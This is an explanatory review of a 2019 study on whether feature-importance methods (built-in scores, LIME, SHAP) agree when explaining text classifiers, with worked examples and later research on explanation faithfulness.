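# "Many Faces of Feature Importance": do methods for explaining text classifiers agree?

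## What did the study compare, and why?

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* compares the words that different explanation methods pick out as important when a text classifier labels a text. A text classifier is a computer program that gives a text, such as a restaurant review, one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". Explanation methods score each word by how much it mattered to the label, and a display can then highlight the words with the highest scores. Vivian Lai, Zheng Cai and Chenhao Tan, all then at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted to know whether different methods highlight the same words, and found that they often do not. They presented the work in Hong Kong in November 2019 at EMNLP-IJCNLP, a joint conference on natural language processing.

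Software uses text classifiers for many small decisions, such as flagging spam and checking whether a generated reply is safe to display (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). Roitman puts the time a specialised model needs at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a large language model. But a label comes without a reason, and people want the reason for different purposes. A decision maker wants to know whether to accept the prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine a doctor whose model predicts flu. The display marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, so the doctor can judge whether that reasoning makes sense.

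A developer is more likely to be looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Yet the important words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class, so the accuracy depended partly on a coincidence in the data. Lai and colleagues point out that regulators might use explanations in a similar way to find biased algorithms.

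Much earlier research had asked how well an explanation reflects the model behind it. Lai and colleagues instead studied the important words as a product that people receive and act on, a view they connect to work on explanation in cognitive science. Their reason is practical. A developer often knows how the model works and has other ways to examine it. Someone deciding on a loan with the model's help usually has neither advantage, so the explanation is their "only exposure to the model". The designer's choice of method would hardly matter if all methods highlighted the same words, but if they differ, it shapes what the user believes about the model in a way the user cannot detect.

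Comparing lists of words cannot show which list is right, and Lai and colleagues expressly avoided judging what makes a good explanation. They took no side in the existing dispute over whether attention weights explain anything. They also left it to later work to study how explanations affect people, though earlier experiments had found that highlighted words alone helped people only a little.

In the study, a *model* is a trained classifier, and a *method* is a procedure that scores how much each word mattered to one of the model's predictions. A word's score is its *feature importance*. Built-in methods take the scores from parts of the model itself, while post-hoc methods compute them with a separate procedure after training. The study applies one built-in method and two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, to each of four types of model.

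### Built-in importance

The simplest model is a linear support vector machine, or SVM. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a coefficient, positive if the word points to one label and negative if it points to the other. To classify a review, the SVM multiplies each word's coefficient by a number representing the word's presence in the text, adds up the results and chooses the label by the sign of the total. A word's built-in importance is the size of its coefficient, ignoring the sign. Lai and colleagues trained two versions with different penalties on large coefficients. The ℓ2 penalty shrinks all the coefficients, while the ℓ1 penalty tends to set many to exactly zero, so the model uses fewer words.

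XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree sorts texts by asking questions about their words, and each question is called a split. The gain of a split is how much it reduces the model's error on the training data. Lai and colleagues scored each word by its average gain over all the splits that use it. This is one of five importance measures in XGBoost's *Python API Reference*; others count the splits or add up the gain. An average favours a word whose few splits each reduce error a lot over a word whose hundreds of splits each reduce it a little. Total gain can also be misleading. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, built two toy models of disease risk and found that coughing had a lower total gain in the model where it mattered more.

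SVM coefficients and XGBoost gains are fixed for the whole model, so "good" has the same score whether or not "not" comes before it. Lai and colleagues explain a single prediction by keeping only the scores for words in that text.

Their third model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. The added attention mechanism gives each token (a word or punctuation mark) a weight, and the network combines information from all the tokens according to these weights before it predicts a label. The weights come from the dot-product formula in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). If a word occurs more than once in a text, Lai and colleagues average its weights so that the LSTM, like the SVM and XGBoost, has one score per word.

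BERT is the most accurate model in the study and the hardest to read scores from. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles, and developers can then train it further on their own tasks. The smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head has its own set of attention weights, and nothing in the design identifies one set as the explanation. Lai and colleagues used the final-layer weights of the first token, a special marker that stands before every text and whose final state feeds the classifier. They scored each word by the weight this marker gives it, averaged over the 12 heads. BERT splits some words into pieces, so they added the pieces' weights together. They also tried other layers, and the maximum over heads instead of the average, and they cite the awkwardness of these choices as one more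 reason to study the scores as a product.

Lai, Cai and Tan describe their BERT set-up inconsistently. The *Supplementary Material for Many Faces of Feature Importance*, on the publisher's site, describes eight layers and attention from the last token. The appendix to their preprint describes 12 layers and attention from the first token, which agrees with the main text and with BERT's design.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can show that a word mattered but not which label it supported. The study therefore ranks words by the absolute value of their scores, even for methods that do show which label a word supported.

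### LIME

In *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, Zia and Malik (2026) still call LIME and SHAP the two most widely adopted post-hoc techniques. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only needs to run a model many times, without access to its internals.

A classifier might give the sentence "great food but slow service" a 70% probability of being positive. To explain that prediction, LIME makes many copies of the sentence, choosing at random how many words to delete from each copy and then which ones. The classifier scores every copy. The probability might fall to 30% without "great", rise to 90% without "slow" and stay at 70% without "food". LIME then gives more weight to copies that keep more of the original, and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Here they would be roughly +0.4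 for "great", −0.2 for "slow" and close to zero for "food". Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of words in the formula to keep it readable.

LIME gives each word one coefficient, so it cannot express that "not" reverses "good". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear formula when a model is strongly non-linear around the text being explained. For simple models, LIME works as it should. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is close to the model's own coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the text. They also found that LIME's coefficients can depend on a setting that controls how quickly a copy of the text loses weight as words are removed. No one has a principled way to choose this setting, and in one of their experiments, changing it turned a word's coefficient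 from negative to positive.

Lai and colleagues fitted each LIME formula to 1,000 altered copies of the text, fewer than the software's default of 5,000. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee of stable coefficients requires a number of copies that rises very steeply with the number of distinct words, so some of LIME's ranking on long reviews may be sampling noise.

The other choice concerns the SVM. LIME expects a probability, but the SVM in the study produced only a label, so Lai and colleagues passed LIME 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. In the toy sentence, deleting "slow" alone would then change nothing, because the label was already positive. "Slow" can get a coefficient only from copies in which its absence flips the label. Such copies occur because LIME often deletes half the words or more, and a copy with half its words missing still gets about half weight under the default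 settings. But LIME never received the graded total behind the SVM's label, whereas it received real probabilities from the other models.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the words are the players and the prediction is the winnings.

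Suppose a classifier gives the text "not good" a 10% probability of being positive. With "good" alone the probability is 90%, with "not" alone it is 40%, and with neither word it is 50%. What a word contributes depends on the order in which the words arrive. If "good" comes first, it adds 40 points, and "not" then takes away 80. If "not" comes first, it takes away 10 points, and "good" then takes away another 30. Averaged over the two orders, "not" scores −45 and "good" scores +5. The scores sum to −40, exactly the distance from 50% to 10%. For a text of M words, the score of word i is

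φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other words, f is the model's prediction when only those words are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values split a prediction into one score per word while meeting three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more. They also showed that LIME's linear fit would return Shapley values if it weighted the copies of the text by a particular formula, which LIME's own weights do not follow.

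The trouble is the number of sets. Two words have four, and 20 words have more than a million. SHAP in practice is therefore a family of shortcuts, and Lai and colleagues used a different one for each type of model:

- For the SVM, a linear explainer multiplies a word's coefficient by the difference between the word's value in this text and its average value. These scores draw on the same coefficients as the built-in ones.
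- For XGBoost, a tree explainer follows the branches of the trees. Lundberg and colleagues designed this algorithm to compute exact values in a fraction of a second.
- For the LSTM and BERT, a deep explainer compares the text with a reference input and passes the difference in output backwards through the network, layer by layer. This is an approximation. Lai and colleagues had to rewrite the step that looks up each word's vector as a matrix multiplication, so that gradients could reach the words.

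The study uses different SHAP algorithms for the SVM and the LSTM, so some of the difference between their two lists may come from the algorithm rather than the model. LIME runs the same procedure on every model, except that the SVM doesn't provide probabilities.

### Tasks and accuracy

The first task is to tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses. Lai and colleagues drew 12,000 reviews, averaging 134.6 tokens, from Yelp's much larger dataset. They counted four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative. They also used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where the task is the same but the texts are single sentences averaging 20.0 tokens.

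The last task, which has the longest texts (163.7 tokens on average), is to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Myle Ott and colleagues began the collection of reviews in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011). For each of 20 Chicago hotels, they took 20 truthful five-star reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write 20 fake ones. They later added negative reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) gives the size of the full collection as 1,600 reviews; Lai and colleagues give 1,200 without explaining the difference. The 2021 paper also reports that people score 57% at telling fake from genuine for the positive reviews and 61% for the negative ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Because people do this task poorly, it is a natural place to offer them a machine's help.

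Lai and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset for testing. The models' accuracy there, in per cent, was:

| Model | Yelp | SST | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ2) | 92.3 | 80.8 | 86.3 |
| SVM (ℓ1) | 91.5 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| XGBoost | 88.8 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| BERT | 95.5 | 92.2 | 90.9 |

The models rank in the same order on every task, with BERT first and XGBoost last, but most of the gaps are small. On the hotel test set of roughly 240 reviews, the LSTM classifies about five more reviews correctly than the ℓ2 SVM. Only BERT's lead on SST is large. Every model learned its task reasonably well, so differences between their lists of important words can't be explained simply by one model's failure to learn.

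## How much did the methods and models agree?

For every text, Lai and colleagues ranked the words by absolute importance and compared the top k, with k up to 10 for Yelp and the hotel reviews and up to 5 for the single sentences of SST. They kept the lists short because a display normally highlights only a few words, and because some methods score most words at exactly zero, so those words can't be ranked.

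"Many Faces of Feature Importance" compares two lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of distinct words across both. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no words in common score 0. Scores run lower than one might expect. For example, two ten-word lists that share five words have 15 distinct words between them, so they score 5/15, or 0.33.

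### A worked example

Lai and colleagues print the top ten words for a Yelp review that recommends a burrito restaurant. With built-in importance, the ℓ2 SVM's list is "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "even", "always", "can", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite". XGBoost's list has the last six of these words, plus "is", "at", "to" and "and". The two lists share 6 of 14 distinct words, a similarity of 0.43. BERT's list, which includes a full stop, shares only "quick" with the SVM's, so that pair scores 1/19, or 0.05. Counting every pair in the same way gives:

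| Pair of models | Shared words (built-in) | Jaccard (built-in) | Shared words (LIME) | Jaccard (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and XGBoost | 6 | 0.43 | 7 | 0.54 |
| SVM and LSTM | 5 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.43 |
| SVM and BERT | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost and LSTM | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost and BERT | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 |
| LSTM and BERT | 5 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.25 |

With LIME, five of the six pairs of models share more words than they do with built-in importance, while the LSTM and BERT share fewer. When the two methods explain the same model, their lists share nine of ten words for XGBoost, five for the SVM, five for the LSTM and one, "enough", for BERT. These counts come from a single review, so they can only illustrate the averages, and some would differ for another review.

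### Agreement between models

For one setting, Yelp with built-in importance and k = 10, Lai and colleagues print the average similarity over the test reviews:

| | SVM (ℓ1) | XGBoost | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ2) | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| SVM (ℓ1) | | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| XGBoost | | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | | | | 0.21 |

A score of 0.76 corresponds to eight or nine shared words out of ten, 0.38 to five or six, and 0.14 to two or three. The two SVMs agree best, as Lai and colleagues had predicted, since both are linear. The next best agreement is between the SVMs and XGBoost. The two deep learning models, the LSTM and BERT, agree less with these three models, and the LSTM's words overlap slightly more with the SVM's than with BERT's.

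The other averages appear only as lines on charts, so the direction of a difference is easier to read reliably than its size. On all three tasks, and with all three methods, the SVM and XGBoost resemble each other more than either resembles a deep learning model. Lai and colleagues also plotted the average similarity between pairs of random word lists as a chance baseline. On SST, with built-in importance, the similarity between XGBoost and the LSTM is below this baseline for k = 1 and k = 2. Two unrelated rankings would match the baseline on average, so a lower score suggests that these two models tend to favour different kinds of words.

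LIME makes models look more alike. The SVM's and the LSTM's lists of important features are more similar under LIME than under built-in importance, on every task and at every k. SHAP tends to have the same effect, though less strongly. Lai and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME depends only on what a model predicts. This is plausible, because models that label over 80% of the same texts correctly must behave alike to some extent. But LIME also fits the same kind of linear formula to every model, which could make the lists more similar even where the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, favours this second explanation for a similar result on mostly tabular data, where the type of model affected LIME's rankings much less than SHAP's. The 2019 data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

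### Agreement between methods on one model

When different methods are applied to the same model, they generally agree least on the deep learning models. LIME and SHAP disagree especially strongly on the LSTM. The choice of method therefore matters less when explaining an SVM than when explaining an LSTM or BERT.

Lai and colleagues expected LIME's words to be closer to SHAP's than to the built-in ones, because LIME and SHAP both treat a prediction as a sum of contributions from single words, but they did not find this. Even within SST, the similarity between LIME and built-in importance can rank first, second or third among the three pairs of methods, depending on the model. So although the two post-hoc methods pick more similar words across models than built-in importance does, they do not reliably agree with each other about any one model. The expectation was doubtful from the start for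 the SVM, because SHAP's linear explainer uses the same coefficients as the built-in scores.

Most pairs of methods still agree well above chance. The exceptions involve BERT, particularly with SHAP, and on the hotel reviews its methods come "much closer to random" than those of the other models. This may be partly due to which layer of BERT's attention Lai and colleagues used. When they tried other layers, the overlap with the SVM's words generally grew from the first layer to the last, so choosing a different layer would have changed BERT's level of agreement. Agreement between methods can also be low on models newer than those of 2019. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, report an average of 0.27 between five methods on a successor to BERT, though from only five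 texts.

### When two models give the same label

Lai and colleagues tested whether the overlap between models is low because they sometimes predict different labels and so point to different evidence. They compared texts where two models predicted the same label with texts where they didn't. The overlap was higher for matching predictions on SST, but not consistently on the other datasets. With LIME on Yelp, and with all three methods on the hotel reviews, the SVM and the LSTM sometimes shared fewer words when their predictions matched. Other pairs of models gave similarly mixed results. Lai and colleagues conclude that models "agree for different reasons and also disagree for different reasons".

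This reading is fair for the texts with matching labels. Two models can give a review the same label while a display highlights mostly different words for each, and Thackshanaramana later found the same when comparing only cases where the models agreed. The comparison with the texts without matching labels is weaker for two reasons.

One limitation is the small number of texts. With two labels, two models disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other right, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For the SVM and the LSTM on the hotel reviews, that sum is 25.3% (13.7% plus 11.6%), so they disagree on at most about 60 of the roughly 240 test reviews. The true number is probably lower, because models tend to misclassify the same difficult texts. An average over so few reviews can easily shift by chance.

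The other is that the ranking uses absolute scores. Suppose two models both put "great" and "slow" at the top of their lists for a mixed review. If one gives more weight to "great" and the other to "slow", they predict opposite labels even though their top words are the same. Agreement on important words is therefore less closely connected to agreement on labels than the hypothesis implied.

### Text length and chance

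The word lists overlap less for longer texts. Lai and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The correlation between a text's length and the similarity of its word lists is mostly negative, and it generally becomes more negative as k grows. When LIME is compared with SHAP, however, some correlations are slightly above zero.

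"Many Faces of Feature Importance" also predicted less overlap on texts with a high type-token ratio (the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words), treating a high ratio as a possible sign of complexity. Instead, overlap increased with the ratio, because the ratio mostly reflects length. Long texts have to repeat words such as "the" and "and", which lowers their ratio. The correlation between ratio and length is −0.92 on Yelp, −0.59 on SST and −0.84 on the hotel reviews. The ratio therefore provides little evidence about complexity, and its result largely repeats the one for length.

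Some of the effect of length is arithmetic, because overlap would fall in longer texts even if both methods chose words at random. Suppose a text has n distinct words and each method picks k of them at random. Each word on the first list has a probability of k/n of being on the second, so the lists share k²/n words on average. With k = 10, that is two words in a text with 50 distinct words, one in a text with 100, and half a word in a text with 200. Lai and colleagues do not make this calculation.

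Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, derived the same formula for a related problem, comparing the sets of features that a selection procedure returns on repeated runs. Her index subtracts the overlap expected by chance. If two lists share r words, it is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

which is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. The burrito review has about 55 distinct words, so random lists of ten would share 1.8 of them. On this index the SVM and XGBoost score about 0.51, while the SVM and BERT score about −0.10, slightly worse than random lists would do on average.

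Lai and colleagues' random baselines show that most pairs agree more than chance on average. But their correlations between similarity and length don't correct for chance, so they don't show how much of the decline would remain after a correction. Some of it might remain, because a long review often contains several words that support the same label, and two methods can pick different ones.

### The very top words, and differences between tasks

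Chance also matters for another failed hypothesis. Lai and colleagues expected more agreement at small k, since different approaches might at least agree on the most important words. Instead, similarity mostly rises with k on SST, rises or stays level on Yelp, and shows no common trend on the hotel reviews.

Random lists would also produce part of the rise on SST. In a sentence with 20 distinct words, two random picks of one word match 5% of the time, while two random picks of five words have an average similarity of about 0.15. Uncorrected scores therefore favour longer lists, which made the test of the hypothesis harder than it appears. The result for k = 1 can still be read without correction, because the average similarity is then the share of texts for which two approaches choose the same top word. For most pairs, this share is not markedly higher than their similarity on longer lists,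 so a designer can't avoid the disagreement by highlighting only one word.

For the same reason, the raw scores can't be used to tell which task has the most agreement. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) warn in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that scores without a correction for chance are not comparable between settings, and SST differs from the other two tasks in both text length and the largest k. The results are visibly more orderly on SST than on the hotel reviews. On SST, agreement about the label generally goes with agreement about the words. This pattern is missing from the hotel reviews, where the order of the methods is also hard to see and BERT's agreement is close to chance.

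The hotel task may be harder to explain because it has few words that clearly indicate the label, like "delicious" or "awful". It also has the longest texts and far fewer training examples than Yelp, and BERT could process only 300 tokens of each hotel review, so its built-in list could not include anything after that point. Because the three tasks differ in all these ways at once, the study cannot show which difference is responsible.

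### Which words the methods choose

Lai and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much a method's chosen words vary from one text to the next. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the distinct words chosen, where p is each word's share of the choices. Suppose a method picks one word from each of four reviews. If it picks "great" every time, the entropy is 0. If it picks "great" twice and "awful" twice, the entropy is 1, and if it picks four different words, the entropy is 2.

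The deep learning models have higher entropy, as predicted, and XGBoost has the lowest. Someone who reads many explanations will see a wider range of highlighted words for the LSTM than for XGBoost. With built-in importance, this is partly because XGBoost's scores are fixed, so a high-scoring word is highlighted whenever it occurs, whereas attention weights change with the context. But the LSTM usually has the highest entropy with LIME and SHAP too. Lai and colleagues think this variety contributes to the low overlap between the LSTM and the other models but isn't the only cause. They left open whether a narrower range of words would help people make better decisions.

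"Many Faces of Feature Importance" also sorts the important words by part of speech. As expected, adjectives matter more in the sentiment tasks than in the hotel task. Earlier research suggested that pronouns would matter in detecting fake reviews, but they don't always, and the LSTM's attention in that task goes heavily to nouns. For every model, determiners such as "the" and "a" make up a smaller share of the important words than of the texts as a whole.

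LIME and SHAP tend to choose a mix of parts of speech closer to that of the full texts than the built-in methods do, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT. For the burrito review, for example, the SVM's built-in list includes "sauce", "seating" and "park", while its LIME list has "the", "be", "and" and "you". Lai and colleagues connect this tendency to the greater similarity between models under post-hoc methods. The tendency does not clearly count in favour of those methods, because picking words at random would also come close to the mix in the full texts. LIME's sampling noise could push its lists towards that mix.

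### What the overlap measure leaves out

The Jaccard similarity does not depend on which label a word supports. If "cheap" supports a positive label on one list and a negative label on the other, it still counts as agreement, although readers would see a contradiction on a display that colours words by label.

The score also ignores order, so two lists with the same ten words in opposite order score 1. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a case from credit scoring in which LIME and SHAP share eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranks only eleventh for SHAP. The cut-off can also overstate disagreement, because a word in tenth place on one list and eleventh on the other counts as a complete miss, even if its scores are almost the same. The study's averages could therefore either understate or overstate the disagreement that a reader would notice.

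Lai and colleagues also report no comparison between repeated training runs of the same model, so their results don't show how much the important words change by chance alone. For neural networks the change can be large. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and three related models twice each on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the layers added on top. They compared the quarter of tokens ranked most important in texts where both copies predicted the same label. For BERT on SST, the average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.68, depending on the method.

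Those figures come from different methods and longer lists, so they can't be compared directly with the 2019 ones. But they suggest that the realistic maximum for a deep learning model is well below 1, while a linear SVM gets practically the same coefficients each time it is trained on the same data. Some of the gap between the deep learning models and the rest may therefore reflect chance variation in a single training run rather than a lasting difference in the words each type of model relies on.

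## Does disagreement mean that explanations are unfaithful?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it seems sensible to people. An explanation can be one without being the other. Suppose a classifier detects fake hotel reviews mainly by their commas. An explanation that highlights the commas would be faithful, but it would look broken to readers. They would find it more reasonable to highlight "luxurious", even though that would misrepresent what the model relied on.

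Lai and colleagues did not conclude that at least one method is unfaithful when two methods highlight different words. They mention faithfulness and plausibility only when reviewing the dispute about attention weights.

Agreement between methods was part of the evidence in that dispute. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested whether attention weights correlate with other importance scores, including scores based on gradients, which measure how quickly a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) reports that the correlation was weak. Jain and Wallace concluded in 2019 that attention is not explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that this depends on what one means by explanation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), they held that attention can be one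 plausible account of a prediction without being the only one. If a prediction can have several acceptable explanations, a method of any kind isn't wrong merely because it differs from another.

### Differences between models

Much of the disagreement in the 2019 study was between models, and disagreement of this kind doesn't count against any method. An SVM and BERT may label the same review by relying on different words. If they do, faithful explanations of the two models have to differ, and a method that highlights the same words for both must be wrong about at least one of them.

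Disagreement raises the question of faithfulness when two methods explain the same prediction of the same model. Lai and colleagues also found this kind of disagreement, especially for the LSTM and BERT.

### Can only one of the explanations be right?

Disagreement between methods implies that some explanations are unfaithful only if the methods measure the same thing and a single correct ranking of the words exists. If both assumptions hold, at most one of several conflicting rankings can be correct, but neither assumption can be taken for granted.

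The toy classifier used earlier to explain SHAP shows how two methods can measure different things. For the text "not good", the Shapley value of "good" was +5 points. A simpler method, leave-one-out, deletes one word and records the change. Without "good", the probability of a positive label rises from 10% to 40%, so leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −30 points. The two methods disagree about which label "good" supports, but both scores are computed correctly. Leave-one-out measures the word's effect in this text, while the Shapley value also counts its effect when "not" is absent.

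The result can also depend on the baseline the text is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and explain its output when both equal 1. With a baseline where both are 0, each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, x₂ gets all the credit, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct for their baselines.

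The methods in the 2019 study differ at least as much. For instance, XGBoost's gains describe the whole model, while LIME's coefficients describe the model's behaviour around one review.

The words in a text don't always have one correct ranking. Suppose a model labels a review positive if it contains "great" or "superb", and the review contains both. Neither word matters more, but a ranked list has to put one of them first. Neely and colleagues add that a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so many rankings may summarise it equally well. People can't always decide the order either, for example when two words together make one sentence contradict another.

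Explanations that disagree may still be unfaithful. Two methods may be designed to estimate the same quantity and one may do it badly, or every method applied to a model may be unfaithful. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since methods with a common flaw tend to make the same mistake.

### What low agreement can show

Neely and colleagues tested how well agreement between methods measures the quality of explanations. Some researchers had begun to cite a higher correlation with an established method as evidence that their modified attention weights were more faithful. Neely and colleagues tested attention and five other methods: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. DeepLIFT is the layer-by-layer procedure behind the deep explainer in the 2019 study. Grad-SHAP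 and Deep-SHAP are versions of these two methods that approximate Shapley values.

The models were a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a lighter version of BERT. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times on each of five datasets and explained its predictions for 500 random test texts per dataset. Two datasets contained single texts to sort by sentiment, and three contained pairs of texts to compare.

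They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, ties aside, is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.27 among the five methods and 0.17 between those methods and attention. A τ of 0.27 means that two methods order about 63 of every 100 word pairs the same way, compared with an expected 50 for random rankings. The average among the five methods was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11, or about 55 pairs in 100, for DistilBERT. These averages exclude comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version because their algorithms are too similar.

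The drop is steep for some pairs of methods on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one of the datasets in the 2019 study:

| Pair of methods | τ for BiLSTM | τ for DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and attention | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Neely and colleagues argue that agreement between methods doesn't measure their quality. If it did, these results would mean that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal, and that the rest can't explain the more complex model and tasks. But without a known correct ranking, a correlation measures only how similar two rankings are, so they recommend that researchers stop grading methods by agreement and test each method directly.

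The recommendation is sound, but the support for it comes from the conceptual arguments that more than one ranking can be valid. The low correlations alone are not enough, because they would also be low if most of the methods simply worked badly on DistilBERT. That possibility is hard to dismiss for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both are supposed to approximate Shapley values, so poor approximation probably explains some of the gap between them. Neely and colleagues say only that the two are not interchangeable. Kendall's τ also counts every word, so a swap between two unimportant words lowers it as much as a swap at the top. A display that highlights only a few words might show less disagreement, or more.

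Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, lean towards the view that disagreement is a sign of unfaithful explanations. They compared six methods on four datasets of tables, news texts and images, and found that disagreement tended to be similar or stronger for more complex models. They suggest that such models are harder to approximate, so the methods may produce "differently false explanations". When the methods ranked the top 11 words for an LSTM that sorted news by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

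The number of features also seems to affect agreement. When Krishna and colleagues divided photographs into regions, LIME and a SHAP method shared about 95% of their top regions, but for individual pixels, the correlation between two gradient-based methods was 0.001.

People who use these methods at work also encounter disagreement. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had encountered it often. In a separate survey, 14 respondents who had seen disagreement in their work described how they dealt with it. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method. Five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues report the first two groups together as 86%, which is 12 of the 14 respondents.

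### Testing the top features directly

A more direct approach is to change the features an explanation ranks highly and see how the model's prediction changes. Chenhao Tan, an author of the 2019 study, did this with Mothilal, Mahajan and others in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). They asked whether a feature is necessary for a prediction, meaning that changing it alone would change the label. They also asked whether it is sufficient, meaning that the label would stay the same as long as the feature did, whatever happened to the others.

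One of their toy models has three features that are either present or absent. It adds 0.4 for the first feature and 0.1 for each of the others, and predicts "yes" if the total is at least 0.5. If the features are the words "delicious", "fresh" and "quick", a review containing all three has a total of 0.6. "Delicious" is necessary for a "yes", because the total without it is 0.2. "Fresh" is not, because the total without it is still 0.5. No word is sufficient, since even "delicious" alone gives only 0.4.

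For real models, Mothilal and colleagues used programs that search for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that receive a different label. To measure necessity, they let the search change only one of the top three features according to LIME or SHAP. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the search change everything else. They tested 200 cases from each of three datasets about income or credit.

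The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing one top feature produced the requested counterfactuals less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced them, and holding a top feature fixed hardly hindered the search. The main exception was a loan dataset with one dominant feature, a grade the lender assigns to each loan. There, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce a single counterfactual, but even this feature had low sufficiency in most of the tests.

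These results are better evidence against a common reading of explanations than against their faithfulness. If a model adds up small contributions from 20 words, no single word may be necessary or sufficient, but a perfectly faithful ranking must still put one of them first. The comparison on the German credit data is also uneven, because it compares one feature with 17. Necessity also generally followed the rankings, with higher-ranked features changing the label more often.

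The hospital case in the same paper is more troubling. Mothilal and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted, using 222 features: 200 possible complaints, 13 measures of severity and 9 demographic details. Altering LIME's third-ranked feature changed the label almost twice as often as altering its first or second. In about 26% of the test cases, this third feature was the severity level that a nurse had assigned on arrival. LIME's and SHAP's importance scores were almost uncorrelated.

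The choice of method could therefore change the outcome of an audit. LIME ranked the complaints as most important on average, which would make the model look fair. SHAP put demographic details such as race and gender first. SHAP's ranks need some caution because it gave many complaints scores close to zero, and its average ranks depend on how one handles ties. The data are also tabular rather than text, though the long list of complaints somewhat resembles a vocabulary, since nearly all of them are absent for any one patient.

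*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a further limit on what importance scores can reveal. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, two models can have identical scores and yet respond in opposite ways when a feature changes. Someone who sees only the scores therefore can't be sure of predicting that response better than by guessing.

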